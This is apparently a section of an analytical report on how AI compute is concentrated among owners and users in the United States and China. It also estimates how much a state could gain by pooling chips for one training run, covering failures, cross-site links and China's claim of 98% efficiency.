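|---|---|---|
| Total (H100e) | 1 million | 1 million |
| Holders | 5 | 55 |
| Holdings (H100e) | 500,000; 200,000; 150,000; 100,000; 50,000 | One of 100,000; nine of 50,000; 45 of 10,000 |
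| Largest holder's share | 50% | 10% |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.325 | 0.037 |
| Effective number of holders | 3.1 | 27 |

Squaring gives small holders very little weight. The 45 smallest holders in the scattered country have 45% of the compute but contribute only 12% of the sum. An analyst who knew the national total but couldn't identify any of these holders would calculate an effective number of 31 instead of 27. Without an independent total, a list that misses small holders can make a country look far more concentrated than it is. In this example, the analyst would have to divide by the 550,000 H100e of the ten known holders, and would get 9.

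When only the largest share, *s*, is known, the effective number must lie between 1/*s* and 1/*s*². If the largest share is 20%, the effective number is at least 5 (five equal holders) and at most 25 (one large holder and many tiny ones).

Neither measure shows how many chips are in one place, so the size of the largest single cluster is a useful third measure. It can rank countries differently from the other two. The biggest company in the concentrated country might spread its 500,000 H100e over ten campuses of 50,000, while the biggest in the scattered country keeps all its 100,000 on one campus.

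### American owners

Epoch AI's estimates cover most of the large owners in the United States. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives the figures for the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025. The other three rows come from estimates discussed in earlier sections.

| Owner | H100e | Share of these eight |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 32% |
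| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 22% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 14% |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 6% |
| CoreWeave | 780,000 | 5% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 4% |
| Tesla (September) | 120,000 | 1% |

Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, and about three quarters of its fleet is its own TPUs. Network World puts the hyperscalers' combined share of the world total at "more than 60%" rather than 71%, but the lower figure matches their share of Nvidia chips alone.

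The effective number of owners is 4.9. The table leaves out Apple, smaller cloud companies and government laboratories. If these organisations have another million H100e between them in small holdings, the number rises to 5.5. American compute is therefore about as concentrated as it would be with five or six owners of equal size.

### American users

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in the ownership table because they rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025.

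| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 842,000–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at that time, allowing one quarter between sale and installation. The five therefore used about 38% of the total. The rest served smaller developers, openly published models, recommendation systems and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

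OpenAI's figure comes mainly from its disclosed power capacity. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are much less certain, because nobody outside the two companies knows how they divide their chips. Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owns and assumes that 69% of it was running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI then guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half, because businesses use them through Google Cloud, and for 57% of the other half:

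$$3.42 \text{ million} \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.58 \text{ million H100e}$$

That leaves about 1.1 million H100e for outside cloud customers and 740,000 for Google's other products, such as search and advertising.

The 57% is mostly guesswork, but some evidence suggests that DeepMind's share is large. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also reported $16.8 billion of central expenses in 2025, mainly for shared AI research, compared with the $19 billion that OpenAI's research and development cost that year. Google also gets its computing more cheaply because it uses its own chips. However, Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and presumably needs a lot of compute too. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's share of the running fleet is 32% to 67%.

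Epoch AI assumes that 1.72 million of Meta's 2.31 million H100e were running and that the company's AI laboratory had 52% of those running. It also adds about 91,000 H100e of rented capacity. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements. It later began hiring AI researchers at great expense and promised them leading levels of compute. Epoch AI calls the resulting range of 33% to 80% rough.

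Compute is much less concentrated by user than by owner. If 80% of the American-owned chips were running, as the one-quarter delay implies, the running chips totalled 12.6 million H100e. Counting each company's laboratory together with its other internal work, Google used about 18% of that total, Meta and OpenAI 14% each, Anthropic 9% and SpaceXAI 5%. If every other user's share was tiny, the effective number of users was about 12, more than twice that of owners. Microsoft and Amazon also run their own AI systems on an unknown number of chips, so the effective number of users is probably somewhat lower.

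### Renting and double counting

An organisation can rent chips from several owners. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic's compute came mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, including most or all of Amazon's 470,000 H100e in Indiana. Anthropic probably also used a site in Mississippi where Amazon had about 200,000 H100e. In 2026, Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier and agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, plus part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that this deal costs up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its cloud computing in 2025.

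The Colossus deal also shows how quickly a table of users goes out of date. SpaceXAI still owns Colossus 1, but its chips should now be counted in Anthropic's row. Adding them to Anthropic's total without removing them from SpaceXAI's would count them twice.

More than two companies can also be involved with the same chip. In early 2026, CoreWeave's two largest customers accounted for 45% and 20% of its revenue, and Epoch AI thinks they are almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from companies like CoreWeave and rents it out to its own customers. If one of those customers is OpenAI, the same chip could appear under CoreWeave as owner, Microsoft as tenant and OpenAI as user.

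A grid with owners in the rows and users in the columns prevents such errors. In this invented example, two cloud companies have a million H100e and two laboratories rent part of it:

| H100e | Laboratory X | Laboratory Y | Owner's own use | Total owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 300,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Cloud B | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| **Total used** | 500,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | **1,000,000** |

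Each chip is in exactly one cell, so the owners' totals and the users' totals each add up to 1 million. Adding the two sets together counts every chip twice and gives 2 million. Laboratory X owns no chips, but it uses more compute than anyone else because it rents from both clouds.

The error is smaller with the real American figures because the table of users covers only five developers. Adding their 6.1 million H100e to the owners' 15.7 million gives 21.8 million, which is 39% too high. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids double counting by listing each cluster under its owner or operator and not again under its tenant.

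Counting contracted capacity as existing capacity is a separate source of error. Air Street Press adds up 26 GW that OpenAI has contracted for, almost 14 times the 1.9 GW OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Most of that capacity doesn't exist yet and doesn't belong in either table.

### What is known about Chinese holders

There is no comparable table for China. Epoch AI's ownership data put all official Chinese purchases in a single group, which consists of sales to companies based in mainland China and doesn't represent government ownership. Treating this group as one holder would give an effective number of 1, as if a single company owned everything. Epoch AI left a breakdown by customer for later work. The data on users covered only American developers when they came out, which Epoch AI (2026) attributes to its greater familiarity with the American industry.

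The most specific evidence is about the large internet companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly had 310,000 Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, and Tencent had 230,000. Converting these counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) is difficult because the result depends on the mix of chips. ByteDance's 310,000 chips would be 310,000 H100e if they were all H800s, but only about 46,000 if they were all H20s.

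ByteDance also seems to have the most data-centre capacity. According to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), SemiAnalysis surveyed about a thousand Chinese data centres and 60 providers, and found that ByteDance takes up about 20% of the country's capacity of more than 24 GW. It leases most of this capacity from other companies, so it ranks much higher in a table of users than in a table of operators.

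Those 4.8 GW can't all be for AI. At the ratio of compute to power in Huawei's Horinger data centre, 4.8 GW would support 2.3 million H100e, nearly the country's official total in September 2026. Most of the capacity must serve ordinary computing or be waiting for equipment.

Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance had increased its planned investment for 2026 and was giving a larger share to Chinese chips. Chen (2026) reported in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker Iluvatar* that one planned order was for at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX. That is almost as many chips as Iluvatar had sold by mid-2025, but only about 9,000 H100e at the conversion factor implied by ChinaTalk's figures.

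The evidence for Alibaba is mainly financial. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan (about €15 billion) in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before. It says the increase went largely to cloud computing and data centres. Tencent announced a nearly threefold increase in its investment. Alibaba's chip division had also sold about 470,000 chips by the time of ChinaTalk's count, but sales figures don't show how many Alibaba kept.

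The difference between making chips and owning them matters even more for Huawei. By the end of 2025 it had made about 700,000 H100e of Ascend chips, most of the Chinese-made total, and sold many of them to other companies. Its own largest known site, Horinger, has 81,000 H100e. Counting every chip Huawei made as its own would greatly overstate its compute and understate its customers' compute.

State telecom operators probably hold a lot of compute too, but there is little evidence about them. According to China Daily, China Mobile is building AI data centres and parks with around a gigawatt of power. If the full gigawatt were IT power, it would support about 480,000 H100e at Horinger's ratio of H100e to power. But a park's planned power capacity doesn't show how many AI chips it has today, or whether China Mobile or its customers will own the chips installed there.

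Local-government computing centres are even harder to count. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes a government-led expansion across the regions, and many of the resulting centres are of poor quality, as earlier sections explained. Chinese officials have published only totals, though they could probably work out how the compute is divided among holders, since the 2025 survey asked companies for each site's capacity and number of chips.

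Research bodies often use machines that belong to someone else. The manufacturer Sugon presented its Sugon 8000 system in 2026. It can support more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips and will serve research institutes, universities, companies and individuals through a national network, according to *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026). 100,000 chips would amount to 13,000 H100e if they were as slow as Baidu's, or 77,000 if they were Huawei's 910C. Sugon may also have installed fewer chips than the system can support.

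The best official evidence on how the compute is divided is a count of large sites. According to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026), China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September 2026. Together they have at least 520,000 chips, equivalent to 78,000 H100e if all are H20s or 400,000 if all are 910Cs. That is between 3% and 15% of the official national total, but the true share could be far higher because some sites may have many more than 10,000 chips. The number of facilities may also differ from the number of companies holding the compute, since one company may own several facilities and several companies may rent space in one.

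These figures can't be added up, because some are in chips and others are in yuan, power or sites. Smuggled chips leave another gap in the breakdown, because they make up between a quarter and a third of the supply count for the end of 2025 and Epoch AI doesn't know how far their buyers overlap with the companies that import chips legally.

### Public, state and military holdings

In Epoch AI's cluster dataset, the private sector's share of computing performance worldwide rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Private clusters grew 2.7 times a year, and public ones, such as those of governments and universities, grew 1.8 times. Over six years, those rates would raise a 40% share to about 88%, which is higher than the reported 80%. The rates may be fitted trends that don't match the end points exactly. The dataset also has a category for joint public and private projects, which could explain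 part of the gap.

Both percentages are shares of the listed clusters, and public clusters are probably overrepresented in the list. If the list captures half of public compute and 15% of private compute, the private share would have been 69% in 2019 and 93% in 2025. So the shift towards companies is probably real, but companies may already have had most of the compute in 2019.

Some public machines are still large. Argonne National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, is getting two systems, Solstice and Equinox, with 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in total. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that would be about 275,000 H100e, half of what xAI owned at the end of 2025. Air Street Press listed both systems as announced but unfinished in July 2026, so they didn't yet belong in a count of operating compute.

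Governments support some AI projects that they do not own. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States promote, and these supplied about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. According to Epoch AI, companies own most of these projects. China's telecom operators are also hard to classify, because they are companies that the state controls. Counting them as public rather than private could considerably increase the public share of China's compute.

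Military use of AI leaves almost no public trace, as Corvino notes in his workload estimate for ChinaTalk. He very roughly estimates that surveillance, military and industrial systems use 45,000 H100e. At his usage rate of 55%, that would require about 82,000 installed chips, or under 5% of the supply count. In any country, a table of owners lists compute that the military uses on a commercial cloud under the cloud company, so even a complete table wouldn't show how much compute the armed forces use.

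### Is China's compute more fragmented?

Many analysts describe China's AI compute as more scattered than America's. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, wrote that the supply of Chinese chips was not enough to train the most advanced models, partly because it was "fragmented across various AI developers". They calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory perform about 10^28 operations a year, but expected dozens of developers to split the chips between them. *China's AI Policies* (2026) likewise contrasts concentration in the United States with a "more distributed ecosystem" in China.

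The evidence on how compute is divided among organisations is mostly a count of developers. Blablová and Rahman cite the phrase "Hundred Model War", which Chinese state media use for the large number of companies making language models, and a warning from Baidu's chief executive that China has too many of these models. But a few companies can hold most of the compute even when there are many developers. If five companies had 18% of the compute each and another 95 shared the remaining 10%, the effective number of holders would be only about 6.

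The scattered local data centres are better evidence because they are actual hardware. They support the claim that China has many small holders, but not the claim that its large holders have a smaller share of national compute than their American counterparts.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* reports Synergy Research Group figures that place Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the nine companies with the most data-centre capacity in the world. ByteDance and Tencent's 540,000 Nvidia chips at the end of 2024 equal 28% of the Nvidia chips that Chinese buyers had legally imported by April 2025. Like ByteDance's 20% of data-centre capacity, these figures are poor substitutes for shares of AI compute, but they do measure what particular companies hold.

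| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Largest owner's share | 32% (Google) | Unknown |
| Largest user's share | About 18% (Google) | About 20% of all data-centre capacity (ByteDance) |
| Effective number of owners | 5 to 6 | Unknown |
| Effective number of users | About 12 | 5 to 25, if ByteDance's 20% also holds for AI |
| Largest known site (H100e) | 1.48 million | 123,000 |
| That site's share of the country's hosted compute | About 4% | 3% to 5% |

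The American shares are for the end of 2025, and the other figures are for late 2026. The site shares use rough projections of 37 million H100e in the United States and 3.6 million in China, and the official Chinese total of 2.6 million. China's largest site could well be bigger than the table shows, because Epoch AI's database covers so few Chinese sites.

These figures do not prove the claim, because China may have twice as many effective users as the United States or fewer than half as many. Comparing American owners with Chinese users would make China look more fragmented, partly because the definitions differ. Compute rented abroad could make Chinese use even more concentrated. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips that they access through partners in other countries. If ByteDance,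 which rents the Johor cluster, used half of Zakaria's figure of one million H100e abroad and a fifth of the compute inside China, it would have 31% of the compute used by Chinese organisations. The American rule of November 2026 may since have reduced that share.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used almost as much compute as the whole of China had, according to the supply count. A Chinese company with a fifth of China's total would have had 360,000 H100e, about a fifth of what OpenAI used and less than any of the five American developers in Epoch AI's table.

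## How much of the total one training run could use

No country can put its whole compute total into one training run. The number of operations available to a run is

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips assigned} \times \text{rated speed} \times \text{fraction of that speed achieved} \times \text{duration}$$

Suppose a country has 2 million H100e, and its largest holder has 15% of them, or 300,000. The holder assigns half of these to a run that lasts 90 days (7.78 million seconds), and the chips achieve 35% of the H100's 16-bit speed:

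$$150{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.35 \times 7.78 \times 10^{6} \approx 4 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

The run takes 324 million H100e-hours, which is more than Nick Corvino's estimate of all the training Chinese developers do in a year. Training at 8 bits, continuing for 180 days, and assigning all of the holder's chips to the run would each double the number of operations.

Pooling every chip in the country would give 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 13 times as much as the single holder gets. Merging the holders accounts for a factor of 6.7, and stopping all other work, which uses half of the chips, accounts for the remaining factor of 2.

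The fraction of rated speed that a training run achieves is uncertain. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 40% to 70% for training frontier models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for two Chinese developers, partly because of the H800's slower connections. In the example, 15% would give 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP and 70% would give 8.1 × 10^26.

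Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, achieves even lower utilization. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If half of the run's chip time went to reinforcement learning at 10%, average utilization would fall to 22.5% and the run would perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Chips that already have other work

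Inference uses many of the chips that a pooled training run would need. Corvino estimated that serving users of Chinese AI requires 431,000 installed H100e, more than three times his figure for training. A government could take some of these chips for the run, but AI companies would lose revenue and their customers would lose the service.

Chips taken over from inference would also be poorly suited to training. Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Taking over their inference chips would therefore mostly add Huawei chips, which the companies had chosen not to train on.

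Idle chips look like an easier source of compute. The China Securities Journal's *从一度电到“一度算力”* (2026) quotes Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, as saying that most customers, excluding foundation model developers, rarely use more than 20% of their GPU capacity in a single business application. He compared them to people who rent a car for a month and drive it for two or three days. DataCanvas charges by computing used, so Fang has a commercial reason to emphasise the waste.

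Even if the 20% figure is right, the other 80% isn't available for a 90-day run. A company may leave its chips idle at night and need all of them the next afternoon, whereas a training run normally needs the same chips continuously. A government could move several customers onto shared chips and free the rest, but it would first have to persuade the customers to give up their own.

### Failures in very large runs

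Adding chips to a run also adds failures. In ordinary synchronous training, all the chips finish each step together, so one broken chip stops the whole run. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta's training made progress 95% to 97% of the time with 32,000 GPUs. With 100,000, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart after each, which leaves 8 minutes of progress in every 18, or 44%.

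Their solution is to divide the chips into groups of several thousand, each with a complete copy of the model. The copies work on different text and, after each batch, combine their gradients, the corrections each copy calculates for the model's values. When a chip fails, its group restarts while the other groups continue. In a test on about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time lost per failure to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. The researchers found no significant loss of model quality, but they tested that on only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

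The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what would happen in a larger pool, if the failure rate per chip and the time lost per failure stayed the same:

| Chips | Time between failures | Effective time, losing 10 minutes | Effective time, losing 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% | 83% |
| 150,000 | 12 minutes | 17% | 75% |
| 500,000 | 3.6 minutes | None | 17% |
| 2 million | 54 seconds | None | None |

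The 18-minute figure may be too low. Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on 32,000 GPUs, which would mean a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs if each server holds eight. But even at that rate, 2 million chips would have a failure every two and a half minutes, which is less than the time needed to recover from one.

Developers will probably keep shortening the recovery time, since American companies are already building sites with over a million H100e. Faster chips also help because fewer are needed. Reaching 2 million H100e takes 800,000 of Nvidia's B200s but about 2.6 million of Huawei's 910Cs, so a Chinese pool would have far more chips that could fail.

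If the 35% in the example applies only while the run is making progress, and the run makes progress 75% of the time, the single holder's run falls from 4 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A much larger pool would lose a larger share of its time, so its advantage would be less than 13-fold.

### Separate sites and slow links

The 150,000 H100e in the example would not fit on China's largest known site, which has 123,000. A Chinese company might therefore have to train across several sites even without a national pool.

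Meta's 98,000 GPUs were in neighbouring buildings, but a message between buildings still took 30 times as long as one within a rack. Salpekar and colleagues therefore kept each copy of the model inside one building or part of a building, because the chips within a copy exchange data constantly. Only the gradients, which the copies exchange once per step, travelled between buildings.

Sending gradients between cities requires a lot of network capacity. One of Meta's models has 2 trillion parameters (the values that training adjusts), and each training step takes about 20 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, a full set of gradients is 4 terabytes. Sending it within one step requires 1.6 terabits per second (Tbps). A link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) would take 320 seconds, 16 times as long as the step.

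A determined company or government could provide 1.6 Tbps between two or three large campuses, since that is sixteen 100 Gbps channels. That bandwidth is harder to justify for small sites, because each site holding a copy of the model has to send a full set of gradients, however few chips it has. A site with a few hundred chips couldn't hold a copy of the size Meta uses.

Sites can also exchange gradients less often. Exchanging them every 100 steps reduces the required capacity from 1.6 Tbps to 16 Gbps, but the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which may make the trained model worse.

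The alternative is pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the site with the next layers. 周, 孙 and colleagues (2025), in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper from China's Purple Mountain Laboratories, consider this the best method for long distances. They estimate that it needs only tens of Gbps, while exchanging gradients needs hundreds even for a cluster of about a thousand chips. Small sites can take part because no site has to hold the whole model, but each has to wait for results from the others.

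Chinese engineers have also improved the links themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network*, report that in a test between Nanjing and Beijing, about 1,000 km apart, better congestion control raised the data rate from 25 to 96 Gbps. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a system that trained a model on 64 Ascend chips in three data centres, using a dedicated optical network to prevent data loss. The published tests of long-distance training are tiny compared with Meta's run on 98,000 GPUs.

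### China's claim of 98% efficiency

In December 2025 China officially opened the Future Network Test Facility, also known as the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI). This experimental network connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical fibre. The facility's director, Liu Yunjie, claims that computing pooled over 2,000 km can reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre with the same amount of compute, according to Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025).

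The article gives no chip count for that figure, which probably comes from the Purple Mountain white paper. The white paper appeared four months earlier and reports 97.95% over the same distance. Liu works at the same laboratory.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 101-billion-parameter model on 24 Nvidia H20s, first at one site and then across two sites connected by more than 2,000 km of fibre. They measured how long each training step took in both setups.

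| Test | Seconds per step | Share of single-site speed |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two sites | 68.4 | 89% |
| Two sites, with competing traffic | 171.1 | 35% |
| Two sites, with competing traffic but reserved network capacity | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two sites, with a 400 Mbps link | 185.3 | 33% |
| Two sites, computing and communicating at the same time | 64.4 | 94% |
| Two sites, with a larger batch | 214.8 (210.4 on one site) | 98% |

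The tests support reserving network capacity. Competing traffic made each step two and a half times as long when no capacity was reserved, but had almost no effect when it was.

The 98% depends on the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes in each step. Using two sites added 3.7 seconds to a step with 30 sequences and 4.4 seconds to one with 128. The delay grew only slightly while the step became more than three times as long, so the percentage improved. A larger batch would bring the percentage closer to 100%, but developers can't enlarge batches indefinitely, because beyond a certain size the model learns very little from the extra sequences.

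The scale is a bigger problem. The 24 H20s have the combined arithmetic speed of fewer than four H100s, while the run in the example uses 150,000. At the speed of the 98% test, the H20s would need more than three years to process a trillion tokens, and Meta trains its models on trillions.

A test on slow chips also overstates how well a long link performs, because slow chips produce less data for the link to carry. On the 400 Mbps link, the 24 chips ran at a third of their single-site speed. If traffic grew in proportion to computing speed, a run on 150,000 H100e would also slow to a third of its single-site speed on a 17 Tbps link. The larger run would actually need less bandwidth than that, because larger models do more arithmetic for each value they send, but a test on 24 chips can't show how much less.

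Liu also said that a model with around 100 billion parameters needs more than 500,000 training steps, and that each takes about 16 seconds on the network, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). At that rate, the run would take about three months. None of the white paper's tests had such short steps, so the 16 seconds must come from a different test or a projection. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* notes that the claims about CENI rest on controlled demonstrations.

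The 98% figure is therefore evidence that a small training job can run efficiently across two distant cities, but not that China could combine its large clusters into one machine.

### Mixed chips and incompatible software

A national pool would contain many types of chip. If two chips each get half of a job and one is twice as fast, the faster one spends half its time waiting. Developers can reduce the waiting by giving the faster chip more of the model's layers, but they also have to allow for differences in memory and network speed.

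Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding four of Iluvatar CoreX's BI150 cards to the 24 H20s. They report that the mixture was 95% as efficient per card as H20s on a single site. Because each BI150 has two processors, counting processors instead of cards lowers the figure to 84%. Total output was 18% higher than in the comparable two-site test with H20s alone, with 17% more cards, so the added cards clearly contributed. The researchers also divided the model differently, which may have affected the result. As with the 98%, nobody knows whether this would hold for tens of thousands of chips.

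Software makes it harder to mix Nvidia and Huawei chips in one training run. Developers write most training programs for Nvidia's CUDA software, while Huawei's chips use Huawei's own system, CANN, which developers often describe as unstable and poorly documented. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to help convert their programs. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. Huawei had disclosed training runs on only several thousand of its own chips.

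A Chinese pool could avoid these problems by using only Nvidia's faster chips. ChinaTalk counts a supply of 1.8 million H100e inside the country. Excluding H20s, AMD chips and Chinese-made chips leaves about 670,000. About two thirds of those are smuggled, and their owners may not want to register them with a government scheme.

Different owners also run their sites differently. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists firewalls and incompatible software among the obstacles to training on GPUs that belong to several institutions and have no single operator. Each site also has its own job queue. In the Purple Mountain system, a shared run can start only when every site has chips free, and if one site gives its chips to a more urgent job, the others have to release theirs. 周 and colleagues conclude that these barriers between owners now limit pooling more than differences between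 chips do.

### Research takes most of the compute

Even a company with identical chips on one campus uses most of its research compute for work other than the final training runs that produce released models. This work includes testing ideas at smaller scales, generating training data and training models that the company never releases.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these figures with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. They assumed that a company pays for training about three months before a release, and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00.

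| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share could be too high because its disclosed spending covers mainly rented computing and omits some equipment it owns.

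These shares measure spending rather than operations. Chips in research projects often sit idle between experiments or after a job fails, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. That share would still be a minority unless research projects used their chips several times less efficiently than final runs.

These results suggest that the illustrative run is somewhat large. It uses half of a holder's chips for 90 days, which is 12% of the holder's chip time for the year. Based on OpenAI's reported $6.8 billion in cloud computing spending in 2024, its final training runs took only about 7% of the total, divided among several models.

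A company behind the frontier could spend a larger share on final runs, because it can copy methods that others have tested. MiniMax's share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is generally true.

### What a state could gain by pooling

A government could order competing companies to work together, which might reduce the compute they need for experiments as well as pool their chips. Suppose five equal laboratories each use 85% of their research compute for experiments and 15% for final runs. If a merged laboratory needed only twice as many experiments as one of the five, it could use 66% of the combined compute for final runs. The saving would be smaller if the five had been testing different ideas, because cutting experiments would then stop useful work.

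Liu and colleagues argue that China should connect its computing sites and have tens of thousands of chips work together, because it is short of advanced chips and its individual sites lag behind the world's best.

China is already building some of the necessary connections. Under the *算力互联互通行动计划*, the government plans to connect public computing resources across different owners, chip designs and regions by 2028. According to China Daily, by September 2026 China had more than 70 transmission channels between computing hubs and other important regions, and the government had approved 17 regional nodes for sharing compute.

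But officials want this network to make computing cheaper and easier to obtain for small and medium-sized businesses, through services such as "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks", which is almost the opposite of supporting a single giant run. 周 and colleagues also have these customers in mind, and expect a typical job to use a few dozen chips for about three days to adapt an existing model to one company's needs. They expect developers of the largest models to keep choosing identical chips in the same city, at no more than three sites.

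The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a more drastic policy, in which the Chinese government merges the leading companies' research and builds a centralised development zone beside a nuclear power station. The merged project gets almost half of the country's AI compute, and the zone receives more than 80% of new chips.

Sending new chips to one place avoids the difficulties of linking old clusters. If the illustrative country doubled its stock in a year, it would add 2 million H100e. Sending 80% of those to the zone would give it 1.6 million, over ten times what the largest holder assigned to its run. The zone would need about 1.3 GW of IT power with Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 3.3 GW with the mix of chips at Huawei's Horinger site. Companies would have to go without most of the new chips they had planned to buy, and a run that size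 would need better ways of handling failures.

China already shows signs of concentration, but on a much smaller scale. *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sugon has opened a cluster for scientific research in Zhengzhou, at the core of the national supercomputing network. Its 60,000 chips would amount to between 8,000 and 46,000 H100e, depending on which Chinese chips they are.

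Linking existing clusters would gain much less than the raw total suggests. The percentages in this table are invented, but they show how quickly several moderate losses add up:

| H100e remaining | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| All chips in the country | 2 million | 2 million |
| Chips that inference can spare | 1 million (50%) | 1.5 million (75%) |
| Of those, on large sites with fast links | 500,000 (50%) | 1.1 million (75%) |
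| Of those, with compatible hardware and software | 250,000 (50%) | 844,000 (75%) |
| After losses from training across sites | 225,000 (90%) | 827,000 (98%) |
| **Compared with the single holder's run** | **1.5 times** | **5.5 times** |

In the pessimistic case, the holder could get the same result on its own by training for 135 days instead of 90. The optimistic case gives a substantial gain, but it assumes 98% efficiency, which engineers have shown only on 24 chips, and it leaves out the extra failures.

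A Chinese pool would also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the government can't move them to a site in China.

Over the next few months, a state-run project would therefore probably manage a training run perhaps two or three times as large as the country's biggest company could. Over a year or more, control of new chips matters much more than links between existing ones, and the largest possible run could grow tenfold.

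### Adding up published models

Another way to compare countries is to add up the compute that their developers used to train published models. Poleg does this for each year in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, using Epoch AI's database of notable models. When a model's developers come from more than one country, Poleg divides its compute equally among those countries. Models without a compute estimate are left out. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

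Adding up the training compute of a country's released models shows how much compute developers have already used, not how much the country has. In the example, all 2 million H100e running for a year at 35% of their 16-bit speed would perform about 2.2 × 10^28 operations. If the country released only the model from the 90-day run, its total would be 4 × 10^26, less than 2% of that capacity. Buying another million chips would not change the total until someone used them to train a model and released it.

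The total also leaves out most research compute. If final runs take 10% to 23% of research compute, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, then even a complete list of released models would miss 77% to 90% of that compute. It would miss military models, failed runs and models used only internally. A country whose developers publish less would appear to have less compute, even if they trained just as much.

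The database assigns each model to its developer's country, regardless of where the chips are, so the total is closer to the compute a country's developers use than to the compute located in the country.

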